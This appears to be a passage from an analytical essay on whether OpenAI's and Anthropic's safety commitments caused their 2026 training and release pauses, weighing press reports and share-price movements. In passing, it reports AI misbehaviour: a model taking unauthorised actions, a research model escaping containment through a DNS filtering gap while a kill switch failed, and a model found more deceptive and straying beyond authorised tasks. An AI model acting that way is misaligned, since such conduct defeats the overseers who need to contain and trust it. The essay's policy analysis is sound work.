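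Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had dropped its general commitment to pause in February. After its own incidents that summer, it suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier parts of those models' reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). One incident involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. So a company without OpenAI's promise took a similar step for a similar length of time. This makes it more likely that OpenAI would have paused some training without its promise, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would also have placed the extra restrictions on Astra.

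Even this comparison would have been wrong in mid-August, when Anthropic appeared to be carrying on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic didn't reveal its own pause until 1 September.

### The September pause and the shelved model

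OpenAI's next pause had a clearer cause. On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of the pause and new safeguards, OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

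The framework may have required a pause here too, because it requires adequate safeguards while a Critical model is in development, and an escape suggests that the safeguards weren't adequate. But it isn't clear that this research model had reached the Critical level. Almost any company would probably have stopped for a while after a model escaped and its kill switch failed, so the pause is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's promises changed what it did. The White House Accord can't explain the pause either, because it was signed nine days after the escape.

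A shortage of computing power may have reduced what OpenAI lost by pausing. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. During the pause, OpenAI could perhaps use some of its training chips to serve customers. If so, the lost training time overstates what OpenAI gave up, though the shortage doesn't explain why the pause began on the day of the escape.

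OpenAI wrote some of the relevant rules only after the pause had begun. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI described its proposals as initial guidelines and said it was working on a framework to formalise them. If it later stops a run because the documentation isn't good enough, before anything has escaped, that will be much better evidence that a commitment can make a company pause.

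On the same day, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had announced in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so a general commitment came before the decision. But the company had not published a pass mark, and outsiders couldn't have predicted which result would stop a release.

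OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it cared only about sales. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, and paying customers would dislike both. Still, the company gave up a planned launch date after a bad test result, and the model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, didn't arrive until November. Publishing both models' test scores next to the required standard would show how much the standard influenced the decision.

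### What Anthropic delayed

Press accounts of Anthropic's 30 November announcement differ on what the company had put off. Ortutay and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general release. CyberScoop reported that the six weeks applied to the public release.

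Amodei's essay describes the pretraining delay and the release pause as separate decisions. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, and runs "from November to January", according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei also writes that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. He doesn't say how long that pause would last. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

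No earlier threshold appears to have required the pretraining delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it adopted the standard and found that it fell short at about the same time. Under Appendix A of its policy, a clear lead over rivals could have made a delay compulsory, but Amodei presents this one as voluntary and says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In September he had called for a slower pace, which would have made doing nothing awkward, but he hadn't promised any particular delay.

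Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so the delay looks like a large sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn, which would have made the delay less risky for Anthropic. Another asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway, in which case it would be calling a normal gap between models a pause.

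An outside evaluator could check whether the delay was real if Anthropic shared its training schedule from October and the gaps between its previous pretraining runs. This wouldn't need a new arrangement, because METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have evaluators inside the company. The delay is real if the October schedule had pretraining starting in November, but if the planned start was always January, the announcement changed nothing about the model.

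Other evidence suggests that Anthropic did more than relabel an ordinary gap between releases as a pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These moves are harder to explain as part of a normal release cycle, especially if the staff are still in their new jobs next summer. But they don't show why Anthropic slowed down. It might have done so to repair its reputation, whatever its policy required. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

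The pause in general release is closer to the opening case of a company with a finished model and unfinished filters. Anthropic still promises to meet the ASL-3 standard for chemical and biological weapons, so if the filters had fallen below that standard, the promise required it to act. Amodei says only that the filters weren't yet good enough for more capable models, without naming the models, the kind of misuse or the size of the shortfall. The promise may well have mattered here, but he gives outsiders almost no information to check whether it did.

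The 14-day wait is much easier to assess in advance. Häggström (2026) quotes its wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. During the wait, any model that advances the frontier can't be used for research aimed at making future models more capable. An outsider can name a breach, such as using the model for that research on day 10. People could still argue about which models advance the frontier, and about research that improves both safety and capability. Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment, so the company could end it without breaking its word.

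How much delay the 14-day wait adds depends on how soon Anthropic would otherwise have used the model. The promise adds four days if safety tests already took ten days before researchers got access, and all 14 if researchers normally started on the first day. Anthropic could settle this by publishing, before its next model is ready, how long researchers usually waited for access to its last few models.

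Häggström thinks the wait is far too short to matter. He imagines that runaway self-improvement might reach its most dangerous stage after six more generations of Claude, by which time the waits would add up to only 84 days. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Both may be right even if Anthropic keeps the promise perfectly and would never have waited without it, because a promise can change a company's behaviour without changing it enough.

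### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. The company was newly listed and had announced a long delay, which executives often fear will alarm shareholders, so the rise is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution. Investors may have thought that better security lowered the risk of a theft, a lawsuit or a government ban. If so, the cost of the precaution to the company, D in the keep-or-break condition, was lower than the lost weeks alone would suggest.

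But the shares had been moving a lot anyway. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that they had dipped below their offering price of $83 the week before. After the essay, they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. That implies a price of about $91.50 just beforehand, so they had already climbed roughly 10% from their low within days. If a share's daily movements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, it moves by 7% or more, up or down, on about one day in six. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, which is too few to establish how much they normally move in a day.

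Investors also had other news to react to. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which might have made its technology seem more valuable. The essay also proposed laws that could hurt or protect the company. Some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful.

The likely cost of the delay is also too small to detect in one day's share price. At the $40m a week from the earlier examples, six weeks would cost $240m, or 0.024% of the value of a company worth $1tn. Even a $10bn loss would be only 1%. Jiang and colleagues could detect an average fall of 0.235% after climate announcements because they studied 2,417 of them. Averaging that many independent events cuts random variation by a factor of about 49.

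If the rise did reflect investors' approval, it would also make the delay weaker evidence of restraint, because a company that gains from being careful doesn't need to bind itself to be careful. A delay while Anthropic's shares were falling and a rival was about to launch would be much better evidence of what it will do when keeping a promise hurts its business.
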